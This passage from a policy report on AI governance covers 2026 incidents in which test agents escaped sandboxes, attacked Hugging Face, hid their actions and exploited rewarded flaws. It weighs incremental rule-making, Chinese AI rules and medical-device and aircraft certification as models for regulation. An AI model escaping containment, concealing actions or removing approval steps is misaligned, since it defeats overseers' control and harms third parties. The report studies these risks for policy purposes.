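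The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts much of the criticism. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) identifies neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel is more worried that current training can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal is misaligned, it can pursue that goal and its surroundings let it do so. All three conditions were present at OpenAI. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

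The critics are right about the immediate cause. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's case is a little harder to blame on carelessness alone, because its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. But OpenAI saw the first escape weeks before the breach became public, and acting on it would have been ordinary good practice.

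The critics' account is weaker on the risks that remain after a company repairs the test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI found its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. The company was responsible for that, as Tucker and colleagues would insist, but a model can carry a habit learned in training into other settings, where better isolation of the test would not help. Anthropic's experiments with edited evidence suggest the same, since Mythos 5 kept attacking when its surroundings looked more real. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, so the risk to an average customer may be small.

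Liability also has limits as a substitute for rules made in advance. Somebody has to discover the harm and trace it, and other victims may not have a security team as capable as Hugging Face's. The sums at stake depend on the damage done, which was modest in these cases, rather than the damage a stronger model might do next time. Tucker and colleagues quote a passage from the panel's brief that raises difficulties about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. Courts could work out a standard of care for testing agents, but probably only after several more cases.

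Holding companies responsible is compatible with adopting new rules. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, shares the objection to the "rogue" framing and uses the breach to ask what outside evaluators should be able to investigate and how companies must respond. OpenAI itself has backed mandatory independent verification in a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, faults both the laboratories' security practices and the regulatory structures that oversee the laboratories.

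The panel also finds that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents, and it calls for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The incidents support this. The same prototype would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI if its environment had been properly sealed, and a test of the model alone would not have revealed that flaw. An inspection of the network alone would not have shown that hundreds of agents would look for a way out and share what they found.

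Its brief adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic, for example, began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and then found an intrusion from January that it had missed for about seven months.

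## What are the limits of making rules in small steps?

China has built its AI rules largely by learning from events. The CAC wrote one rule for recommendation feeds, another for deepfakes and a third for chatbots, each time extending or repairing what it already had. In this approach, called incremental rule-making, officials write small, targeted rules and revise or add to them as problems appear. They can't learn from an intrusion that nobody notices for seven months. The theory behind incremental rule-making is about sixty years older than the Chinese rules, and it gives a fairly good idea of where the method should work.

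### The case for muddling through

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued for making policy in small steps in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He thought that neither officials nor social scientists knew enough about society to avoid repeated mistakes in predicting a policy's effects. In his view, a wise official therefore expects any policy to achieve only part of its purpose and to have some unwanted effects.

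Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) reprints a passage in which Lindblom lists four advantages of small changes. Officials have some idea what a small step will do because they have taken similar steps before. They don't need big jumps with unforeseeable results, because they never expect a policy to solve the problem for good. They can test the predictions behind each step when they take the next one. And they can often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

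Acquisition Talk, a blog on American defence procurement, uses the passage to criticise how the Pentagon starts weapons programmes. Officials estimate a programme's lifetime cost, which commits them to forecasts of future threats, technologies and even the economy. Anyone drafting a comprehensive AI law has to make similar guesses.

Lindblom also wanted the people affected by a policy to take part in making it. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he relied on these "partisans" continually adjusting to one another to help prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. China's early rulemaking included some participation of this kind, since journalists and labour researchers got protections for couriers into a regulation about news feeds. Participation is harder to arrange for AI agents, because the people they harm may have no connection with them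 beforehand. For example, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and couldn't have objected to them.

Lindblom's account of why policymaking is difficult has held up better than his method of making policy in small steps. According to *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing*, the evidence that people reason within narrow limits, and that conflicting preferences shape policy, has grown since 1959. Hardly anyone now uses his method as a complete strategy, but parts of it are common in many applied fields, often alongside optimising techniques from the comprehensive planning he opposed. An official can therefore accept that predictions will be poor and still doubt that a small step is always the right response.

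### Easy to change or easy to understand

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations understood these problems well, but by then their cities were full of cars and change was harder.

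Waiting until regulators know more about a technology's harms makes those harms harder to remove. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that harmful effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing that a technology has often become part of the whole economic and social fabric before anyone discovers its undesirable consequences.

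Custom chatbots are not yet very entrenched, since three of China's largest technology companies closed theirs within about two weeks in 2026. An agent that dispatches a province's electricity would be much harder to remove. If the Chinese government meets its 2027 target for adopting agents, officials will have less time to change the rules for agents while that is still easy.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it should do little damage that they can repair quickly. Genus and Stirling note that he also looked for warning signs of inflexible technology, which were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle. Training a frontier model has most of these features, while a small app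 that calls the model has almost none apart from its dependence on the model. Gradual correction therefore suits some AI products but not others.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody knows how much to spend. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. The mistakes might also be trivial or rare. Croy responds to this problem by arguing that ignorance comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could predict its effects much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car.

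Agents in 2026 are more like the electric car. Fraud, stolen passwords and accidental deletion are old problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now published accounts of agents breaking into other people's systems. Most of that evidence came from tests, before the companies had sold the models or customers had come to depend on them. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a weaker excuse for regulators to wait than it might seem.

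### When the law describes an old product

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected research on the problem before generative AI existed. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland describes privacy regulations that address a "snapshot" of a technology that has already changed.

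Marchant's chapter, as Askland summarises it, attributes the gap both to decades of exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower. One of Marchant's examples is an American air pollution law in which Congress tied cities' obligations to a particular ozone standard and did not allow for changes to it, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Enforcing the obligations unaltered after an update would have been absurd, and anyone who expected science to advance could have foreseen the problem.

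The training thresholds in AI laws carry a similar risk, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* warned in 2025, though the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation.

Late technical standards can also cause delay. Gardhouse and colleagues (2026) found that the standards for Europe's high-risk systems were late, and that the duties on stand-alone systems will now start 80 months after the Commission proposed them. Much of that delay came after lawmakers had voted, so the date a law passes can be a poor measure of how quickly a government has acted.

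Askland argues that officials learn about a new technology more easily if they follow it from early on than if they wait until it is almost in use. Those who start late may also find it "locked in", meaning so tied to other systems that they can hardly change it.

### What small steps need

Lindblom's advantages don't hold everywhere. Read together with Collingridge and the work on pacing, his argument depends on five conditions:

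- People can see when something has gone wrong. Otherwise the next step is no better informed than the last.
- The mistake is small enough for a country to afford it as a lesson.
- Somebody can undo the damage, or at least stop it from continuing.
- People notice the mistake before the product changes again. Otherwise they are collecting evidence about something that no longer exists.
- The legal categories still fit, because experience helps only if the next system resembles the last one.

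Lindblom's account also assumes that officials control the size of each step, which isn't true for AI. The CAC decides how much its rules change but not how far developers advance the technology in the meantime, so a small change in the law can accompany a very large change in the product.

### Chatbots

Chatbots meet these conditions reasonably well. Their mistakes appear on a screen, where users can photograph them and officials can reproduce them by typing a question. A bad answer usually reaches one person and does harm only if that person acts on it. The provider can then block that answer for all users.

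Officials also corrected a mistake before the rule took effect. Companies and scholars objected to the April 2023 draft's requirement that content be "true and accurate", and the CAC softened it within three months. This is close to what Lindblom recommended. The legal category has lasted too, since "text, images, audio, video" still fairly describes what a chatbot produces.

Each of these has exceptions. Providing instructions for a biological weapon would not be a small mistake, and nobody can withdraw a fake video once a million people have copied it. Emotional dependence is hard to see, and the companion measures that address it took effect almost three years after the Interim Measures.

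### Agents

Agents do worse, although how much worse depends on what their owners let them do.

Mistakes by more autonomous systems are harder to see. Anthropic overlooked its January intrusion until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and an office agent that switches off an approval step may leave only one changed word in a file as evidence. When a company uses the agent internally, the public doesn't see even that. A log of the agent's actions helps if someone reads it.

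The damage an agent's mistake can do depends mainly on the agent's permissions. An agent with 500 yuan to spend can't waste more than 500 yuan. But a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and the copies can work together, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack did modest damage, which is some evidence that a country can learn from such incidents without serious harm, though the models involved are no longer the strongest.

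Undoing the damage is sometimes easy and sometimes impossible. Hugging Face, for instance, can't make its copied repositories secret again.

Agents also change quickly. If a company updates its office agent every two weeks, a fault that goes unnoticed for seven months persists through about 15 versions. By the time anyone investigates, the agent's tools, memory and model may have changed. The legal category "content" also fits agents badly, because it doesn't cover the payments they make, and the broader definition in the May 2026 policy isn't binding.

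Even so, an agent that sorts one person's notes, records each change and can undo them all suits gradual regulation about as well as a chatbot does. Whether a system meets the conditions depends more on how people deploy it than on whether they call it an agent. Regulators could make more agents meet them, for instance by requiring logs or spending limits. As Croy warned, someone would have to pay for this, and officials would have to require it before seeing the mistakes that justified the cost.

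### How far the technology moves in the meantime

It is possible to estimate how much a technology improves while officials write a rule for it. Suppose its capability doubles every *d* months and the rule takes *L* months from the first draft until it applies. Over that time, capability grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A common measure of agents' capability, from METR, is the length of task they can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months among the newest models at the time. The table uses both figures. The dates for the two oldest Chinese rules come from Sheehan.

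| Rule | From draft or proposal to application | Growth at one doubling every 7 months | Growth at one doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's recommendation provisions | 6 months (August 2021 to March 2022) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| China's deep synthesis provisions | 11 months (January 2022 to January 2023) | 3 times | 7 times |
| China's Interim Measures | 4 months (April to August 2023) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
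| EU AI Act, up to the duties on general-purpose models | 52 months (April 2021 to August 2025) | About 170 times | About 8,200 times |

The last column gives an idea of what would happen if lawmakers took as long over a new rule as they did over these, while capability was doubling every four months. It isn't a history of these rules, because the faster rate applied only to recent models.

On these figures the Chinese rule does better than the European law by a factor of more than a hundred, but the factor is only about three if both are counted from fairer starting dates. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers agreed on one only in December 2023. Counting from then gives 20 months and growth of about 7 times. The CAC was responding to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so the Chinese count should start earlier, at that release. That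 gives eight and a half months and growth of about 2.3 times.

A quick rule also goes on ageing after it takes effect. From the draft of the Interim Measures to December 2026 is 44 months, enough for growth of nearly 80 times at the slower rate. If officials replace a rule every *R* months, then just before the replacement applies, capability has grown since the old draft by

2^((L + R)/d)

Revising rules often matters much more than drafting them quickly. If capability doubles every seven months, and officials take four months to write a rule and replace it after two years, capability grows 16-fold (2⁴) between the start of drafting and the rule's replacement. Cutting drafting to two months lowers that growth only to about 13-fold, while replacing the rule after one year instead of two lowers it to about 5-fold.

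China's record is less impressive by this standard. The deep synthesis provisions took effect ten months after the recommendation provisions, and the Interim Measures seven months after that. The companion measures, the next binding rules for a particular kind of generative service, followed 35 months later. The steps grew further apart even though the technology was probably advancing faster.

The time it takes to discover a problem also counts. If an intrusion goes unnoticed for seven months and officials then take four months to write a rule about it, capability will have tripled in those eleven months at the slower rate and grown almost sevenfold at the faster one.

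### Why task length is not risk

None of these numbers measures danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and few businesses would leave an agent unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. An agent that can do a week of programming inside a sealed test environment may threaten nobody. But a change that takes a person a few seconds, such as switching "true" to "false" in a company's release policy, can remove the check that protects all the company's customers.

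Laws also do not go out of date in proportion to this 170-fold growth. A ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent works just as well when agents can complete longer tasks, because the harm it describes is the same. But a modest improvement can matter a great deal if it leads companies to give agents payment accounts for the first time.

Task length matters most to whether making rules in small steps can work. A user has six chances an hour to notice a mistake when an agent reports back every ten minutes, but may have only one chance a day when it works until evening before reporting. As companies give agents longer tasks, people probably see fewer of the steps in between, so errors are harder to notice and have more time to grow unless the company adds checks along the way.

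### What each step leaves behind

Sheehan defends the Chinese approach by arguing that each rule leaves regulators better equipped to write the next. He compares the algorithm registry to scaffolding because it is a standard way of collecting information, which a ministry can include in a new regulation while refining what companies must disclose. Even if today's disclosures turn out to be useless, regulators will still have the registry. Officials also get to know the important companies and learn what they themselves don't understand, so they can train or hire people to fill the gaps.

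Later events support him on the tools. The companion measures reused the registry in 2026, more than four years after the CAC created it for recommendation feeds. Officials could focus on what was new about AI companions, such as dependence and users in crisis, because they already had a procedure for collecting the paperwork.

Sheehan reports that Chinese policy analysts hoped to learn from the debates over Europe's AI Act first, but the Act moved so slowly that China had to proceed without it. When a rule proved inadequate, regulators issued another to fill the gap. This confused companies, which regulators considered an acceptable drawback.

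The European experience also supports small steps. The comprehensive law that the Commission proposed in 2021 left out the models that would matter most two years later, yet critics often compare small steps with a comprehensive law that gets things right. Lawmakers could add those models because the law had not yet passed. If they had passed the proposal quickly, they would have had to reopen a very large law instead of writing a short new rule.

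Sheehan also expected the narrow rules to prepare the way for a general AI law. China's cabinet announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft that year. In August 2026, a Foreign Ministry official still described the work on broader legislation as research, which he said China was speeding up. So far, the narrow rules have helped officials add more narrow rules.

### Gaps, inherited categories and habits

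Narrow rules leave gaps between them. An AI travel agent that can make payments falls between travel and finance rules, and an office agent for a company's own staff falls outside both the Interim Measures and the companion measures. Several rules can also apply to a single product. Sheehan found that some companies had to complete more than five filings for one app, because each covered a different algorithm. As a result, a company in China may file several times for a popular consumer app, while a grid company doesn't file for its agent. Something similar happened in biology, where a 2010 European Science Foundation report, quoted by Askland, stated that most scientists are "overwhelmed" when they review all the rules on using human tissue in research.

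Early categories also tend to stay in use. The phrase about "public opinion properties" and "social mobilization capabilities" is older than any of China's AI rules. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security used it in their 2018 provisions on security assessments for internet services. The CAC carried it over into the recommendation rules, where it made sense for news feeds. As Sheehan points out, the text of those rules never uses the term "artificial intelligence". The CAC then used the phrase in the deep synthesis provisions and again in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, where it still determines which generative services need a security assessment.

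This looks a lot like the entrenchment Collingridge described, except that it has happened to a legal test. Other rules, application forms and more than a thousand filed services now depend on the phrase, so replacing it with a test of what an agent can do would mean changing many things at once. Officials can more easily add a new test beside the old one, as they did with the companion measures' triggers, but companies then have to meet both.

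Leaving revision to a single agency also has risks. Askland recalls that in 1982 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi opposed letting agencies update old statutes. Calabresi thought they had too narrow a view, would revise too seldom, preferred the status quo and were open to influence from the companies they regulated. The first worry fits the CAC, whose expertise is in online content. Calabresi wanted judges to update the statutes instead. Askland replies that this would conflict with the role of judges in most civil law countries, and China is one of them. China's Supreme People's Court has told judges to consider an AI system's autonomy when they decide who was at fault, but the court can't write the missing duties.

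Companies may also get used to controlling the wrong risk. A Chinese provider needs staff, software and a budget to keep its keyword library and its bank of test questions up to date. When it must make its agents safer, it will be tempted to give the work to its existing team, which knows how to find banned sentences.

There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Concordia AI found that protection against misuse improved while loss-of-control safety stagnated, which is consistent with it but also with several other explanations. Some content work may even help, since a company that already tests its models every month can add new tests to that routine.

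### Rules that encourage the industry

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang makes a more basic criticism in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and that the government uses them mostly to signal that it wants the industry to grow.

Zhang's argument relies on what legal theorists call the expressive power of law. A law can change behaviour through penalties, but it can also show people what the state wants and help them coordinate. She thinks this is especially important in China, where officials and courts answer to superiors and watch for changes in policy. Several ministries have to agree on a regulation before they issue it, so its text is a more reliable signal than a speech. When the final Interim Measures came out softer than the draft, investors, local governments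 and judges could all draw the same conclusion.

Zhang's evidence, from early 2024, is mostly about how lightly the rules had affected companies. Eleven firms received approval to launch their services on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Lawyers told her that from late 2023 many companies only had to register with a local office. She knew of no case in which the authorities had used the new AI rules to hold a company liable for an infringement. She also cites a count of 238 large models in China, only about 40 of them approved, as a sign of how much activity the rules left out. This is weaker evidence, because some of the unapproved models may have been research projects or still waiting for a decision.

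In her account, the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests. The rules on information are strict, however, because the state has a strong interest in controlling it.

Some later events fit her account. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court cited the industry's early stage as a reason against heavier liability, and half the items in the May 2026 policy on agents describe uses the government wants to encourage. Others fit it less well. By July 2026 the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a single campaign, and the companion measures protect users from dependence and manipulation, an aim that has little to do with growth or censorship. Her claim that the rules offer little protection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, at least for people who use chatbots.

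Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than they seem to, because Sheehan describes what officials have become able to do, while Zhang describes their reasons for acting. A registry and a trained staff would help if the leadership decided to control dangerous agents strictly, but they don't make that decision more likely.

Zhang expects China's government to act forcefully once a danger is plain, because inaction would damage its legitimacy. She worries about the delay before then. Many AI risks remain speculative until late, and the harm may be very hard to reverse by the time senior officials are convinced. She sees the same pattern of late and drastic action in the government's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market.

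Making rules in small steps has a serious limit, because a government that acts only on clear evidence must be able to recover from the first clear incident. The intrusions of 2026 were recoverable, and most of them began in American laboratories, so China could learn from them with almost no harm to itself. By December, China had responded mainly with official warnings and a voluntary framework.

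## Which ways of writing rules keep up with a changing technology?

Regulators can be slow to write rules and still do well if the rules keep working when the product changes. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have faced this problem for decades, because manufacturers keep altering products that officials have already approved. Most designs proposed for AI rules have hardly any track record yet, but the methods used for devices and aircraft have a long one, including some well-documented failures.

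### Comparing a new product with an old one

In the United States, many moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The predicate may itself have been approved for sale by comparison with an older device. Many of these chains begin with a device that was already on sale in 1976, when Congress created the system, and whose manufacturer never had to prove to the FDA that it was safe.

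Each comparison can be reasonable while the whole chain covers a great distance. If every version may be up to 10% more powerful than the last, the tenth successor can exceed the original by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

although no reviewer ever considered a difference larger than 10%.

The standard example is the ASR, an artificial hip made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and the wear released metal particles into the patient's body. Metal-on-metal hips avoided clinical trials by claiming equivalence to earlier devices, called predicates (UCSF, 2013). *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced the ASR's ancestry through 95 earlier devices. It reports that many devices used as predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors have stopped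 using some of them.

The hip's high failure rate was visible in Australia's register of joint replacements after nine months. A clinical trial might have revealed it before the hip went on general sale, according to a passage from the article quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval, with clinical evidence, for metal-on-metal hips.

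The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, to review the procedure. In 2011 the institute concluded that 510(k) generally does not establish whether a device is safe and effective, and that it could not be fixed to do so as long as clearance depends on equivalence. It recommended replacing the procedure, though it said it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe. The FDA still clears around 3,000 devices a year through 510(k). Companies know what they have to show, and reviewers only have to decide whether a new device is equivalent to an earlier one. The drawback is that a device may be cleared without anyone ever having asked whether it is safe and effective.

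China's lighter registration procedure has a similar weakness, since an app that calls a filed model can skip the security assessment. The app is only one step removed from the filed model, but it may have tools that the original chatbot lacked. Europe's Code of Practice also lets a company do less testing on a model that is about as safe as an earlier reference model. A regulator can limit how far systems move from what was tested by requiring companies to measure every change from the last version that evaluators fully tested, instead of the last version released.

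Testing an AI model is faster and easier than testing an artificial hip. A clinical trial takes years and needs willing patients, whereas a developer can run the same automated tests on each new model in days. AI regulators therefore have less reason to accept resemblance to an earlier product as a substitute for a test. Resemblance is also harder to define for AI agents, because two agents with the same model may not behave alike, while two implants with the same shape and materials probably will.

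### A new aircraft on an old certificate

The first Boeing 737 flew in 1967. Fifty years later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as a change to that aircraft. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, reviewers focus on the new parts and whatever those parts affect, and much of the rest can meet older requirements.

The MAX had bigger engines, mounted further forward, which altered its handling in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Each activation relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an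 Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA invited aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions to examine what had gone wrong. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. Separate groups of officials had received information about it in fragments, which made its importance hard for any of them to see. The review recommended assessing each change from the top down, by its effect on the whole aircraft and its crew.

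A committee of the US House of Representatives was harsher in September 2020, blaming faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The committee also said Boeing had a commercial motive for keeping the MAX similar to older 737s, because this would spare airlines the expense of simulator training for their pilots.

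A panel appointed by the Department of Transportation, however, did not blame the method. It reported in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have led to closer scrutiny. That is possible, because a full review would have relied on many of the same assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But the international review better explains why the software's growth mattered so little to officials at the time, since it found that they were looking at separate pieces, each of which looked like a modest change.

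The office agent that loses an approval step while its filing stays the same is a similar case. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. An AI filing form could copy this almost directly by asking for everything the agent does without a person's command.

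Disclosure would achieve less for AI, though, because the developer of an agent may not know what it will do. Boeing's engineers could state exactly what MCAS would do for a given sensor reading, but the right people never put the facts together. Mistakes are also unusually easy to discover in aviation, since crashes are public and investigators recover the flight recorders. Even so, it took two crashes before authorities grounded the MAX around the world, which they did within days of the second.

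### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has more recently taken a different approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the FDA's August 2025 guidance, write that the exemption holds only if the manufacturer makes the changes as the plan specifies. FDA guidance has a separate procedure for changing an authorised plan.

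*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes such an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The company retrained the program on data from one set of patients and tested it on others. The new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets for both finding the disease and ruling it out. The developers also had to check that it performed no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Because the original targets stayed in force, a series of slightly worse updates could not lower the standard.

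Few companies use these plans. Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The public record included all four elements the researchers looked for in 72% of those plans, and lacked at least one element in the other dozen or so.

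Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Timing may be a simpler explanation for part of it, since the FDA authorised the first plan only in the third quarter of 2023 and finished its first full guidance in December 2024. Many manufacturers may also prefer not to change an approved product. The count doesn't show whether devices with plans are safer, which is what other regulators would most like to know before copying the idea.

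Europe has copied it anyway, at least in the text of its law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider defined in advance are exempt. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description of those changes must be. A vague description would make the exemption very wide, and a provider that writes a precise one can't be sure a regulator will find it precise enough.

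For an agent, the plan could list the permitted changes and the tests each must pass. The office agent's provider might get advance permission to retrain the model on newer documents and to add tools that can only read files, provided that every version still stops for approval in a fixed set of tasks. The provider would need to apply again to let the agent send email or to remove an approval step.

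The FDA's method works because a lung test has a single purpose and doctors broadly agree on what counts as a correct result. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an authorised plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Companies that make AI agents routinely replace the underlying model, and the new one may have abilities nobody listed beforehand. Advance approval could therefore cover many small updates but not the large ones, which officials would have more time to review.

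### Duties that begin at a measured capability

The argument for capability triggers is that AI abilities can improve in large jumps. The law names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and stricter duties begin when tests show that a model has it. European and American lawmakers mostly chose to measure training compute instead, but that can't detect a small model that has become dangerous through better training or tools, whereas a capability test can. The trigger also doesn't need updating each time the technology improves, because the danger it describes stays the same.

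Nearly all the experience with capability thresholds so far comes from companies. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold for biological and similar weapons, but the company said it could no longer rule this out. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

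Both decisions depended on who had to prove what. A law that imposes duties only after a regulator proves the danger would have required nothing in either case. If duties apply unless the developer can rule out the danger, uncertainty leads to more caution, and developers have a reason to pay for better tests. The second approach seems better suited to severe harms, though it would be excessive for minor ones.

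Companies lose some certainty under either version. They can estimate their training compute before they start, but they learn a model's abilities only afterwards, and the measurement is noisy. On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone can move the score of a model that solves half of them by about ten percentage points in either direction. A company whose model is near the threshold might therefore get different results when it repeats the test. Regulators could require several tests, or begin lighter duties below the threshold, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines do.

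Regulators would also need people who can tell a good test from a poor one. If the developer runs the test, chooses the tools and writes the report, the regulator has delegated the decision, much as the FAA did with Boeing. Independent testing would reduce this problem, but few governments have many people with the skills it requires.

China's current five-year plan calls for exploring the related ideas of "trigger-based" regulation and sandboxes for new kinds of business, according to Fu, Chang and Su (2026) in *智能之治*. Trigger-based regulation roughly means leaving a business alone until it crosses a line that regulators have set in advance. The plan's wording is general and does not commit the government to testing models for dangerous abilities.

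### Rules that expire

A legislature can also make a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause instead requires officials to reconsider the rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing.

An expiry date can make lawmakers vote on a rule again, but they may use that vote to make the rule permanent. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and put a time limit on 16 of its provisions. When it renewed the act in 2006, it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

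The FDA's authority to collect fees from device manufacturers is a closer comparison. It expires every five years, so Congress has to pass a new law to renew it and usually amends other parts of device regulation at the same time. The 2012 renewal came two years after the hip recall and one year after the Institute of Medicine's report. This was about as good a chance to replace 510(k) as reformers could expect, but Congress kept it. A deadline can put a subject on the agenda, but companies that depend on the existing rule will also take part in the debate, and they usually know the date years ahead.

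If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about 380-fold over a five-year renewal cycle. With a one-year cycle, it would grow only about threefold between renewals, but annual renewal would take up a great deal of legislative time, and companies would find it hard to plan around duties that might lapse every year.

From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers each year, since these are the part most likely to go out of date, and to send recommendations to the legislature. The law's duties stay in force throughout, so there is no gap if lawmakers can't agree on changes. This takes less work than letting the law expire and renewing it, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

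The choice between letting a rule expire and requiring a review should probably depend on what would happen if nobody acted. Little damage is done if a paperwork duty expires. But if a rule on dangerous capabilities expired during a political dispute, the strongest models could be left unregulated, so review is safer for rules of that kind.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with a limited number of customers and some relief from the normal rules. Software engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a sealed environment for testing agents, but a regulatory sandbox may involve real customers and real money.

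Britain's financial regulator opened one of the first regulatory sandboxes in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that start-ups accepted into it raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable firms. This is decent evidence that sandboxes help companies, probably because investors take admission as a sign of quality, but it doesn't show whether customers were harmed less.

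Chinese scholars often recommend regulatory sandboxes. Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, recommend them so that legislation can respond faster. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in an interview with *Legal Daily* (2026), supports them along with procedures that tolerate and correct mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide AI sandboxes. A company in a sandbox that follows the supervisors' guidance in good faith is protected from the Act's fines, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

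The better argument for sandboxes is that they build officials' expertise. Officials who watch an agent make bookings for three months will see which actions users want to approve and which logs help after a mistake, and they could write much better rules from that than from a self-assessment. But each participant takes staff time, so a small office can supervise only a few companies. Those companies may gain an advantage over competitors, and officials who have spent months helping a product succeed may find it harder to judge it.

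A trial is also bad at finding rare harms. If an agent completes 10,000 supervised tasks without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 300 serious mistakes daily after the full launch. A sandbox suits systems whose harms stay small, such as a booking agent with a spending limit. A model that may be able to break into other companies' systems needs to be tested in a sealed environment first, and the incidents of 2026 showed that developers don't always seal it.

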